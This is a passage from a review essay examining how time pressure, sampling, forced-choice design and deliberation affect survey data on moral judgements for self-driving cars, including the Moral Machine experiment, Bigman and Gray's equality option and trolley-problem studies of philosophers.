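The result is weaker than it sounds because the comparison changed the equipment as well as the time limit, and the estimates were imprecise. The preference for the young changed by an estimated 1.0 on the scale of the model's weights, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 4.4, so it could have changed considerably in either direction. Even with unlimited time, people gave 72% of their answers to text and 82% of their answers to street scenes within the other group's time limit. The study therefore mostly compared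 people who had to answer within about four seconds with people who chose to. Developers can't learn from it how a few minutes of thought would change people's judgements.

The second study, which left out animals, put 93 people in virtual reality and tested each of them under both the four-second limits and much shorter ones (1.2 seconds for street scenes and 1.6 for text). The shorter limits weakened the preference for the young by 3.0 (95% interval 1.4 to 4.8) and the preference against the elderly by 2.5 (0.8 to 4.3). Each reduction was a little over a third of the preference's average size. The preference for women may have weakened too, but the evidence was inconclusive.

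People gave much the same answers to text and street scenes. The clear exception was that they valued the elderly more highly in the second study's street scenes. Some participants said they had taken longer there to tell elderly figures from other adults, so the difference may have come from trouble recognising them. Sütfeld and colleagues also think that text which mentions little except a person's age may draw too much attention to it. The omission bias was 1.4 in the first study (0.4 to 2.6) and 0.6 in the second (−0.1 to 1.3), where it may have been zero. Both are small compared with the 8 or 9 for being young. The shortest time limits did not increase the bias, whereas they would have if people had simply run out of time to change lanes.

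Time pressure seems more likely to add random error than to bring out different values. The preferences by age moved towards indifference, as they would if more of the answers were accidental. If haste brought out different values, we would expect some preference to reverse or a new one to appear.

Sütfeld and colleagues could not determine whether time pressure changed people's moral judgement, because different causes could produce the same answers. People may have pressed the wrong key, mistaken an old man for a younger one, or run out of time to consider his age. Some may also regard everyone as equal when hurried. Since they still have to hit somebody, they would choose at random, and their answers would be indistinguishable from mistakes. A better experiment would let people look at both figures for as long as they liked before the clock started, and ask them afterwards whom they had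 seen. It would also offer a third answer for those who would treat both alike.

### Pedestrian or passenger

Frank and colleagues ran seven studies using pairs of still pictures modelled on the Moral Machine, in which a car killed either a pedestrian or its passenger. In Study 1, they recruited 807 Americans and gave them either 5 or 30 seconds to say which outcome the car should be programmed to produce. People sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of fast decisions and 36.5% of slow ones. Random error can't explain this difference, because accidental clicks would have pulled the fast figure towards 50%, and it is further from 50% than the slow one.

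Participants imagined themselves as the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer. The table gives the percentage of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrian in the five studies that varied the time limit. The figure before the slash is for fast decisions, and the one after it is for slow decisions.

| | As pedestrian | As passenger | As observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: one passenger, car heading for the pedestrian | 17.5 / 28.7 | 23.1 / 42.2 | 23.8 / 38.1 |
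| Study 2: one passenger, car heading for a barrier | 17.0 / 24.2 | 22.0 / 41.3 | 22.4 / 29.1 |
| Study 3: two adult passengers | 4.3 / 60.0 | 28.8 / 50.0 | 26.4 / 42.2 |
| Study 4: an adult and a child as passengers | 11.5 / 56.6 | 34.4 / 50.0 | 34.0 / 57.4 |
| Study 7: 28 different dilemmas | 32.1 / 43.1 | 54.9 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 49.6 |

In all 15 comparisons people spared the pedestrian more often when they had to hurry.

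Study 2 tested whether participants simply preferred to swerve. In Study 1 the car was heading for the pedestrian, so it had to swerve to spare him. In Study 2 it was heading for a barrier and would kill its passenger unless it swerved. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that neither a preference for action nor an omission bias explains them.

Study 3 added a second passenger. Averaged over the three roles, people who decided slowly chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 51% of the time, compared with 32% in Study 2, while those who decided fast stayed at 20%. This fits dual-process theory, since only the people with more time seem to have counted the passengers. But fast answers also favoured the pedestrian in Studies 1 and 2, where there was only one life on each side. A simpler explanation is that people in a hurry fall back on a rule against running over pedestrians. Frank and colleagues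 mention such a norm, which Americans learn when they are young.

In Study 4, replacing one of the adult passengers with a child made no significant difference. Studies 5 and 6 had no time limits. In Study 5, the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian were about 2.2 times as high when the passenger sat in the back, apparently because people see someone in the front seat as responsible for the car, even though it drives itself. In Study 6, people were more inclined to spare a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who crossed lawfully, but they may have thought the light was for the car. In Study 7, which used clearer pictures, crossing on red multiplied the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian by 3.6. Unlike in Study 4, having a child among the passengers also made a difference, raising those odds by 50%.

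### People who answered too late or too early

The online results have a serious problem. The survey software let people answer after their time had run out, so Frank and colleagues dropped everyone in the fast group who took more than seven seconds and everyone in the slow group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 people in Study 1 (24.6%) and between 27% and 29% in Studies 2 to 4.

Random assignment makes two groups alike apart from chance, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the time limit. Excluding people who didn't keep to their group's timing may have undone this, because it removed people who never hurry from the fast group and people who always answer quickly from the slow one.

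Suppose that 30 in every 100 people always answer within seven seconds, 50 do so only when told to hurry, and 20 never do. Suppose also that 10% of the always-quick people and 42% of everyone else would sacrifice the pedestrian, and that a time limit never changes anyone's mind. The fast group then keeps 30 always-quick people and 50 others, and 30% of these 80 sacrifice the pedestrian. The slow group loses its always-quick people, and 42% of the rest sacrifice the pedestrian. The gap is 12 points, not far below the 15 points in Study 1, even though haste had no effect. These exclusions remove 25% of the sample, about as many as Frank and colleagues removed.

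Some evidence supports the assumption that quick responders give different answers. In Studies 5 and 6, where everyone could take as long as they liked, those who took longer were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian. Frank and colleagues see this as further evidence that thinking time changes the answer, but it could also mean that different sorts of people take different amounts of time. Their checks supported seven seconds as the dividing line between intuitive and deliberate answers, but dropping people who fell on the wrong side is a problem wherever the line is drawn. Comparing everyone in their originally assigned groups, including those who answered too late, would have been safer, even if the difference had turned out smaller.

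Study 7 is a better test. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people judged 28 dilemmas in each of the three roles, with a limit of either 5 or 60 seconds. The software enforced the limits and showed any missed dilemma again later, so Frank and colleagues didn't have to exclude anyone. In the observer's role, people sacrificed the pedestrians in 38.8% of fast decisions and 49.6% of slow ones. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the exclusions, but its size is uncertain because the 10,752 answers came from only 128 people, each of whom had only one time limit. The reported regression adjusts for traits such as age and gender, but otherwise treats one person's 84 answers as if 84 different people had given them.

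People also favoured their imagined role more when they had less time to answer. Under the short limit, they sacrificed the pedestrians 23 percentage points more often when imagining themselves as passengers than as pedestrians, compared with 15 points under the long limit.

These results are easier to reconcile with the Osnabrück results than they look. Frank's fast answers had a limit of five seconds, longer than the four seconds allowed in the Osnabrück "slow" trials, so "fast" and "slow" aren't comparable across the experiments. The questions also differed. A familiar rule about pedestrians helps people decide between a pedestrian and a passenger, but not when both potential victims are standing in the road. Perhaps a limit of a few seconds shifts answers when such a rule favours one side, while a limit of about one second makes answers less consistent whatever the question. This is a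 conjecture, since neither group varied both the question and the time limit.

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues slightly supports Frank's result. They showed 406 people eight crashes each, let them answer "no preference", and gave about half of them a 15-second limit, roughly the average response time in a pilot. With the limit, 64.4% of answers were for the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians, compared with 60.8% without it. Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the difference to an instinct to swerve. But the car in their pictures was always heading for the pedestrians, so the difference could also come from a preference for sparing pedestrians, which Frank's Study 2 makes more likely.

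The difference is fragile. It was only just significant (p = 0.047), and about 90 of the answers under the time limit (5.7%) came too late to count. If none of those 90 would have been for swerving, the difference disappears. The share of "no preference" answers was about 19% with or without the limit, so mild time pressure did not make people more indifferent. The perspective of the picture made no significant difference, contrary to what Frank and colleagues found.

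### Haste in trolley cases

Outside traffic, an influential demonstration is *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011), which largely separated reading from answering. Sixty-seven students in Basel read each dilemma, for a little under half a minute on average, before seeing the question of whether the action was morally right. One group had eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering.

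The time limit mattered in dilemmas such as throwing someone off an overcrowded lifeboat, where the agent uses force on the victim and the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The hurried group rejected the sacrifice in 52% of these cases and the unhurried group in 31%. When the death was a side effect, or when the agent acted from a distance, the groups did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig simply told 80 students either to answer intuitively or to deliberate, and the figures were almost the same (50% and 32%).

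Another 34 people spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They rejected the sacrifice in 31% of the lifeboat-type cases, just as often as those who had spent the three minutes thinking. A pause may therefore be enough to change the answer, even without conscious reasoning.

Traffic dilemmas are closer to the cases in which Suter and Hertwig found no effect, because a car that swerves doesn't manhandle anyone or use the death of the person it hits as a means of saving the others. Their experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that haste will distort answers about cars. The shift towards pedestrians that Frank found needs a separate explanation, such as the rule against running them over.

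Larger studies have not confirmed that time pressure generally makes people favour duty over saving more lives. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, compared 543 people under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. Under pressure, 48.6% of answers were utilitarian, compared with 45.3% after a delay. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists studies in which time pressure made utilitarian judgements less common, made them more common or had no effect, and others in which the effect depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500.

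*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies limited or extended the time for an answer, while others occupied people's attention, tired them out, or encouraged them to reflect. The average effect was in the direction dual-process theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant, even for the personal dilemmas where it should be strongest. Because the average combines these methods, it does not isolate the effect of time limits. Rehren also excluded studies that asked what people would do or which outcome they preferred, so the analysis does not cover choices in a driving simulator. The meta-analysis undermines the theory's general prediction, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* disputes the theory itself, but Frank's finding about pedestrians could still be correct.

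Time pressure has consistently shifted people's choices in some other tasks. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people, those who had to decide quickly favoured equal outcomes over efficient ones more than those who had to wait. If the same held for risk, hurried respondents would give more weight to equality between road users and less to the average risk, which would change how a planner like Geisslinger's drives. But the participants were allocating money, and the effect may not apply to injuries. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an effect closer to random error. Participants under time pressure were more inclined to punish the other player in a game regardless of what that player had done.

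### Calmer answers, stronger preferences

In the Osnabrück results, the same people favoured the young over the old more strongly when they had about four seconds to answer than when they had little more than one. This suggests that the age preference, which people object to, is not a product of panic that developers could remove by giving respondents more time. Removing severe time pressure can instead move the training data further from the position of the German transport ministry's ethics commission, which rules out considering a person's age or gender in a crash.

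The weights from the 2017 experiment give a rough idea of the size of this change. In the slow trials, a boy had a weight of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which implies that 65.5% of drivers would spare the boy rather than the man. If extreme haste halved this difference, as it halved the range of the weights, the figure would fall to 58%. These two weights are imprecise, and a model that gave all single humans the same weight predicted the choices about equally well.

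Frank's results raise a similar difficulty, because extra time made people less protective of pedestrians. In the laboratory study, observers' slow decisions favoured pedestrians and passengers equally often, although pedestrians don't have a car's body to protect them.

What the stronger preference for the young means depends on why it was weaker under time pressure. If hurried people pressed the wrong key or misread a figure's age, they favoured the young all along and their mistakes hid it. If they had no time to consider age, the preference takes more than a second to form, so it is less of a gut reaction than its critics might assume. Either way, panic did not create the preference, so a developer who wants to keep it out of the car will need a reason other than haste. She has good reason to discard one-second answers, since they contain so many mistakes, but she should expect the remaining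 answers to favour the young more strongly.

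## How do social background and prejudice enter the answers?

Many of the people in the experiments on haste were students or paid online workers. Giving them more time to answer would not have made them more typical or changed the attitudes they brought with them.

Social background can affect training data in three ways. A survey may attract some groups and miss others, so that the answers of young men, for example, are treated as everyone's. A respondent's culture or imagined role in the scenario may shape the answer, as when people who picture themselves as the passenger choose to protect the passenger. And respondents of every background may value some victims less than others, such as a homeless person less than an executive. Each problem needs a different correction. Researchers can reweight a lopsided sample, makers can fit cars to the country where they drive, and regulators can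 forbid cars to use factors such as social status.

### What the Moral Machine measured

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million visitors in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million choices on the Moral Machine website. The site opened in June 2016, and the analysis covers answers up to December 2017. Each session had 13 scenes in which a self-driving car's brakes failed and it could either stay on course or swerve.

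Each session included two scenes for each of six contrasts: people against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against overweight, and high against low social status. The remaining scene was random. The software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the potential victims included passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

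Awad and colleagues used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the difference that one feature makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over the other features in the scenes. As an example with invented percentages, suppose people spare the young in 80% of answers when the car is heading for the old, and in 69% when it is heading for the young. If the two situations are equally common, people spare the young in 74.5% of all answers and the old in 25.5%. The effect of being young is then 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49.

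Awad and colleagues found an effect of 49 percentage points for age. This means that about three in four answers favoured the young, not that 49% of people did.

Awad and colleagues also give a figure of 0.06 for staying on course rather than swerving, but they show the other seven effects only as bars in a chart. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* gives numbers for these: 0.58 for sparing people rather than pets, 0.51 for sparing more lives, 0.35 for sparing pedestrians who cross legally, 0.35 for higher status, 0.16 for the fit, 0.12 for women and 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers. The order matches the original chart, but the original article does not print the 0.35 for either lawfulness or status, so both figures are best read as approximate.

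The status effect comes only from scenes with executives and homeless people. Awad and colleagues left out scenes with doctors, pregnant women or criminals, because a preference for a doctor over a criminal may have little to do with status. An effect of 0.35 means about two answers in three spared the executive.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the designers set against each other. In the main analysis, the young always faced the old. If half the scenes had set one young group against another, a young group would have died in each of those scenes whatever the visitor chose. The effect of age would then have been about 0.25 instead of 0.49, with no change in anyone's values. A developer therefore can't directly compare AMCEs from different surveys.

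### Who played, and what reweighting can fix

Most visitors who gave their details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that participants selected themselves and say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They add that the sample probably resembles the technically minded people who will use self-driving cars first. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is only to learn what customers will accept, but not if the aim includes learning what pedestrians think.

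Reweighting corrects a lopsided sample by counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. For gender, it makes little difference. Awad and colleagues compared the answers of 492,921 visitors by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics shifted a preference by as much as 0.1, and none reversed one. One of the largest differences was that men were less inclined than women to spare women, by 0.06. (The article prints this as 0.06%, but the regression scores each answer as 0 or 1, so it should mean about 6 percentage points.)

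About 70% of the participants were men, and participants spared women in about 56% of answers. This implies that male participants spared women in roughly 54% of cases and female participants in roughly 60%. Weighting the sexes equally would raise the overall figure from 56% to 57%.

Awad and colleagues also reweighted the American answers by age, gender, income and education together, sorting respondents into 300 cells and matching the cells to a large census survey. Twenty cells had no Moral Machine respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the census sample. The strong preferences hardly changed. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers did not keep its direction and rank.

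This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main American results. But reweighting assumes that the women who played resemble the women who didn't, and likewise for every other demographic group. People who find it repugnant to rank lives may have closed the page, and the researchers did not record why visitors left. If a third of every group had left for this reason, the sample's proportions would not change, but the answers would come only from people willing to choose.

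Worldwide averages raise another problem, which is how much each country should count. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied more than their share of respondents. Awad and colleagues consider keeping these proportions, or weighting countries equally or by population. Luxembourg would count as much as India under equal weights, while India and China would dominate under population weights. Awad and colleagues call each option justifiable and open to criticism. The choice is partly political because it determines whose opinions the car learns from.

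Even a perfectly representative sample reproduces any prejudices the population has. Suppose that one person in 500 is homeless, that no homeless person would sacrifice a homeless victim for an executive, and that 67.5% of everyone else would. A survey that included homeless people in proportion to their numbers would still find 67.4% in favour of saving the executive. Larger minorities can be outvoted too. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair's *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* gives the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly rather than the young.

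Because the differences between groups are small, Awad and colleagues would have found much the same preferences with more women or more poor people in the sample. This is only limited reassurance, because reweighting the sample cannot remove a prejudice that all these groups share.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues found larger differences between countries than between groups of individuals. They calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then measured how far each effect was from its average across countries. An algorithm grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters.

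The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its visitors had a weaker preference for the young and for people of high status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Its visitors had stronger preferences for the young, people of high status, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for people over pets. The same clusters appeared among visitors who used only the pictures, so differences in translation probably don't explain them.

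These are mostly differences in strength, which is easy to forget when researchers rescale the results. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) compares robots controlled by language models with the preferences of four countries. It uses scores from the Moral Machine's website, which assign 0 to the country with the weakest preference and 1 to the country with the strongest. The United States scores 0.68 for sparing the larger group, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00.

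Japan's zero means that its preference for sparing the larger group was the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, not that Japanese visitors were indifferent to numbers. The original chart plots this preference on a scale from about 0.4 to 0.6, and an effect of 0.4 means that 70% of answers spare the larger group. An engineer who read the zero as indifference would build a car for Japan that ignored how many people it was about to hit.

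Another recent project, *SimBench* (2025), tests how well language models simulate human answers, including those of the same 492,921 Moral Machine volunteers, grouped by country. Its instructions describe the model as a user of the Moral Machine website. That description fits the volunteers, but a user in Mexico is not a typical Mexican. Both projects reuse answers from visitors who chose to play, so a model could match those answers perfectly and still misrepresent the views of a country's population.

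Across 98 countries, Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing high-status people was stronger where incomes were more unequal (the rank correlation was 0.41, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed exactly). They suggest that people who encounter inequality every day may come to accept it in their moral judgements, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both economic inequality and the preference.

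Self-selection might also explain part of the link between inequality and the preference for high-status victims. In a very unequal country, people with the leisure and internet connection to play an online game may have less in common with the poor than players elsewhere do. Awad and colleagues see the relationship between preferences and economic conditions as a sign that their data are reliable, and the link with inequality remained when they controlled for several other national characteristics. But these controls do not show how a country's players differ from its other citizens.

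Whatever the cause, the correlation is a strong argument against fitting every moral weight to the country, which Awad and colleagues do not propose. A car with weights fitted this way would favor executives over homeless people most strongly where the poor are already furthest behind. The weights would also change at borders. Germany is in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, so a pedestrian's status would count for more once a German car crossed into France.

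Adapting cars to each country makes more sense when the difference is in how people behave on the road. Respondents from poorer countries and from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues attribute this to respondents' experience of rules that people often break and authorities seldom enforce. In a city where everyone crosses on red, doing so may be weak evidence that a pedestrian is reckless. A car there should slow down because people are likely to step out, which doesn't require giving anyone's life a different value.

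### Forced choices and the equality option

Moral Machine visitors could not say that a victim's age or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this design makes people appear to want unequal treatment. They asked people directly how makers should program cars, with one question for each feature, such as age.

Their first study used 2,352 people from samples that roughly represented the American and British populations. One group had to choose, for instance, between killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The other group could also choose an equality option, under which the car would treat the lives of both equally.

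Among participants who had to choose between children and the elderly, 96.1% favoured the children. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 77.3% did so, while only 22.2% favoured the children and 0.5% the elderly. The change was even larger for gender. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Because the samples were roughly representative, the Moral Machine's skewed recruitment can't explain why people favoured women when forced to choose.

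Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that anybody wanted racist cars, because a forced choice records a slight or unwilling preference in the same way as a firm conviction.

The equality option was the only answer that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought that nobody would die. In a second study of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Support for saving the children rose to 38.8%, but 61.1% still chose equal treatment. Most people also wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the only personal feature that most people wanted the car to consider, with 53.1% choosing to spare those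 who obeyed the law.

The rise from 22.2% to 38.8% suggests that the wording mattered, but its exact effect is unclear because part of the rise may come from differences between the respondents. The first study drew respondents from both countries, while the second used a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk.

In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that used only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also used personal features. This is weaker evidence about age, because the second car used age, gender and status together, so participants could not choose a car that gave priority to children but not to executives.

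### What the sliders showed

In a reply published with the critique, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the equality option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the rewording had reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

They also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 scenes, visitors who agreed to answer more questions saw nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider ran from saving the young to saving the old, so a visitor could express indifference by choosing the middle. The software set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier answers. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, a total of 585,531 people.

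The preferences for people over pets, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians remained strong on the slider. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, staying on course and protecting pedestrians, preferences that had also been weak in the scenes. Status was the only clear discrepancy, as visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the scenes but favoured equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on this bias.

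Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people left the age slider near the young end because they did not want to contradict the choices they had just made. This is plausible because the slider's starting position was based on those choices, so anyone who did not move it confirmed them. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had moved the slider, though they had started from such a position too.

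But a desire for consistency can't be the whole explanation, because people moved the status slider to the middle, and consistency should have kept that one in place too. They seem to have been more willing to give up a preference for executives than a preference for children.

The two research groups' results on age are also closer than they look. Suppose that Moral Machine visitors who believed in equal treatment ignored age and decided on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally. They would spare the young and the old equally often, so the AMCE would equal the share of people who favour the young minus the share who favour the old. In Bigman and Gray's reworded survey, those shares were 38.8% and 0.1%, which predicts an effect of 0.39. The effect in the Moral Machine was 0.49. The table makes the same comparison for other personal features. Where only the share for equal treatment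 is known, it gives the largest effect that the remaining answers could produce.

| Feature | Chose equal treatment in the reworded survey | Predicted AMCE | AMCE in the Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 61.1% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Status | 84.7% | at most 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fitness | 88.8% | at most 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Gender | 92.6% | at most 0.07 | 0.12 |

The calculation is rough. It predicts 0.81 for the number of lives, far above the 0.51 in the Moral Machine, probably because people weighed numbers against other features in the scenes but not in the survey. Still, the gap in the table is largest for status, which matches the slider results. The preference for executives looks like a systematic distortion that people reject when they can. The preference for the young is contested, since a large minority upholds it even when they can choose equal treatment.

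This affects how hard it is to keep a factor out of the car's decisions altogether. A regulator who excludes status will offend few people. Excluding age, as the German ethics commission demands, is riskier. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that many people would accept the principle of equal treatment, but it is harder to defend that principle after a child has died than to agree to it in a survey.

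### What would it mean to treat people equally?

A car that ignores age must still choose a path. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that respondents may have understood "treat equally" in different ways. Some may have wanted the car to disregard personal features and follow a general rule, such as staying in its lane. Others may have wanted it to choose at random, or wanted experts to decide.

These readings can lead to very different results. If a car has to hit either one person or three, a random choice kills the three half the time. In the first of Bigman and Gray's studies, 39.7% chose equal treatment when asked whether to save more people or fewer, while only 0.3% wanted to save fewer. It seems unlikely that so many people wanted the car to choose at random. Some may have meant only that each life has the same value, which is also a common reason for saving the larger group.

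In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replace "equality" with impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics must not influence who dies. Impartiality excludes certain reasons but doesn't determine what the car should do, so the car also needs a decision rule. It could choose at random, always stay on course, or alternate between staying on course and swerving in successive dilemmas.

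Sometimes a single rule is not enough. In one of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left kills the child, swerving right kills the mother, and staying on course kills both. All three options are impartial if the car ignores who the two people are. A rule of inaction would kill both, and a random choice among the three options would do so a third of the time. They suggest ruling out the option that kills both, then choosing at random between the other two.

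The researchers presented dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each dilemma appeared in three versions, with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and the impartial rule they liked most was inaction, not random choice. The researchers argue that people in earlier studies may have supported random choice only because it was the one impartial option available.

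Inaction is easy to program, but it doesn't give everyone the same chance of survival, because the person in the car's path always dies. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine, at 0.06. People may therefore favour inaction more to avoid choosing between two people than for its own sake.

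## Does lazy thinking distort moral judgement, and does effort improve it?

Some respondents who want the car to stay in its lane may have picked that answer because it takes the least thought. Taking the first adequate answer out of habit, when more thought is possible, is called cognitive laziness, and it differs from lack of time. A driver with one second to choose can't think for longer, whereas someone answering an online survey for 25 cents usually can, but has little reason to. More time would help the driver but not the respondent, who already has time she isn't using.

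### How to recognise a lazy answer

Psychologists often measure this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. The best-known problem asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Since checking takes only a few seconds, the traditional view is that people who answer "10 cents" did not make the effort to check.

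De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives a reason to doubt this. When researchers asked for an immediate answer and then a slower one, people who ended up with the correct answer, 5 cents, had typically given it at the start, so they succeeded through better first guesses rather than extra effort. A low score may therefore reflect weak arithmetic or poor intuitions about numbers as much as laziness.

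Experimenters can also interfere with thinking by imposing cognitive load, a second task that occupies the mind. Rehren describes typical tasks, such as memorising a pattern of dots on a four-by-four grid, or listening to a list of numbers and counting the primes. If people answer differently under load, they probably put more thought into their answers without it. But load resembles time pressure more than laziness, because it reduces people's ability to think rather than their willingness.

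Surveys mostly rely on attention checks, such as an easy question about the scenario or a minimum response time. These catch people who click without reading, but someone can read every word, pass the check and still settle for the first answer that seems good enough.

Careless clicking does little harm if it is random, but leaving a default answer in place does more. Suppose that 55% of attentive respondents want the car to swerve, but one in ten of all respondents leaves a preselected "stay in lane" untouched. Only 49.5% of the recorded answers will then favour swerving, so the survey will wrongly show a majority for staying in lane.

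A traffic dilemma has a default even without a preselected answer, because the car will do something if nobody intervenes. Omission bias, the preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action, favours this default and appeared weakly among the Osnabrück drivers. *Sensitivity to moral principles predicts both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* describes it as one of three common aversions: people object more to causing harm than to allowing it, more to direct than to indirect harm, and more to harm used as a means than to harm that is a by-product of helping others. A respondent may refuse to swerve into a bystander because she thinks killing is worse than letting die or because staying in lane spares her a decision, and her recorded answer is the same in both cases.

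### Second thoughts

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) tested whether deliberation corrects people's first moral reactions. Participants read a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several and gave the first answer that came to mind, under a tight deadline and while memorising a complex pattern. They then answered again with no time limit and nothing to memorise.

In the large majority of cases in which people accepted the sacrifice in their second answer, they had also accepted it in their first. De Neys reports that Vega and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021. This contradicts dual-process theory's prediction that people who end up accepting the sacrifice will usually have rejected it at first.

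The totals can shift slightly even when very few people correct their first answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept the sacrifice at first and 40 reject it. After thinking, 6 of the 40 switch to accepting it and 2 of the 60 switch to rejecting it. Acceptance rises from 60% to 64%, in the direction the theory predicts, but 58 of the final 64 had accepted it from the start.

People who reject the sacrifice also seem to notice the number of lives at stake. They generally take longer and feel less confident when killing one person would save five than when killing five would save one, where duty and consequences agree. De Neys cites studies that found this even when people were under cognitive load. This suggests that the number of lives saved can influence people's intuitions as well as their deliberate reasoning.

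The experiment has three limitations. Nobody can prove that the first answers involved no deliberation, although De Neys notes that shorter deadlines and heavier mental loads typically made no difference. People may also have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which could explain why few changed their minds but not why so many first answers were already utilitarian. The most serious limitation for studying laziness is that participants could think before their second answer but didn't have to, so a lazy participant could just repeat the first. The experiment shows that offering people time seldom changes their answers, which is useful to anyone designing a survey, but it doesn't show how thinking hard would affect those answers.

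*On the Wrong Track* treats dual-process theory's claims about deontological and utilitarian judgements separately. Bago and De Neys's results count against the claim about utilitarian judgements but do little to undermine the one about deontological judgements. Joshua Greene, who developed the theory, concedes in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that De Neys makes a compelling case that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still sees strong evidence for separate emotional and rational responses, especially from patients with brain lesions, but says the theory needs revision.

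### Philosophers who were told to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas changed the judgements of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. Philosophers spend years on cases like these, but that effort did not protect them from this irrelevant influence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether effort helps under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley cases in random order. One was the familiar switch case. The other involved saving five people either by pushing someone into the vehicle's path or, in another version, by pulling a lever to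 drop him there through a trapdoor.

Half the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. They also had to wait 15 seconds before each question. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switching scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed pushing or dropping, so the order moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of pushing hardly changed (5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when second). The table shows how many people gave both actions the same rating.

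| | Switching came first | Switching came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who judged pushing and switching | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who judged dropping and switching | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' larger shift may be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them. In the whole sample, neither philosophical training nor the instructions to reflect significantly reduced the order effect, and the sample was probably large enough to detect even a modest reduction. One analysis gave weak evidence of a slightly smaller effect among philosophers. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers too.

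In the study, 77% of the philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems, and they showed no smaller an order effect than those who didn't. This counts against the idea that people are right to change their answer about the switch because reading about the footbridge first teaches them something relevant.

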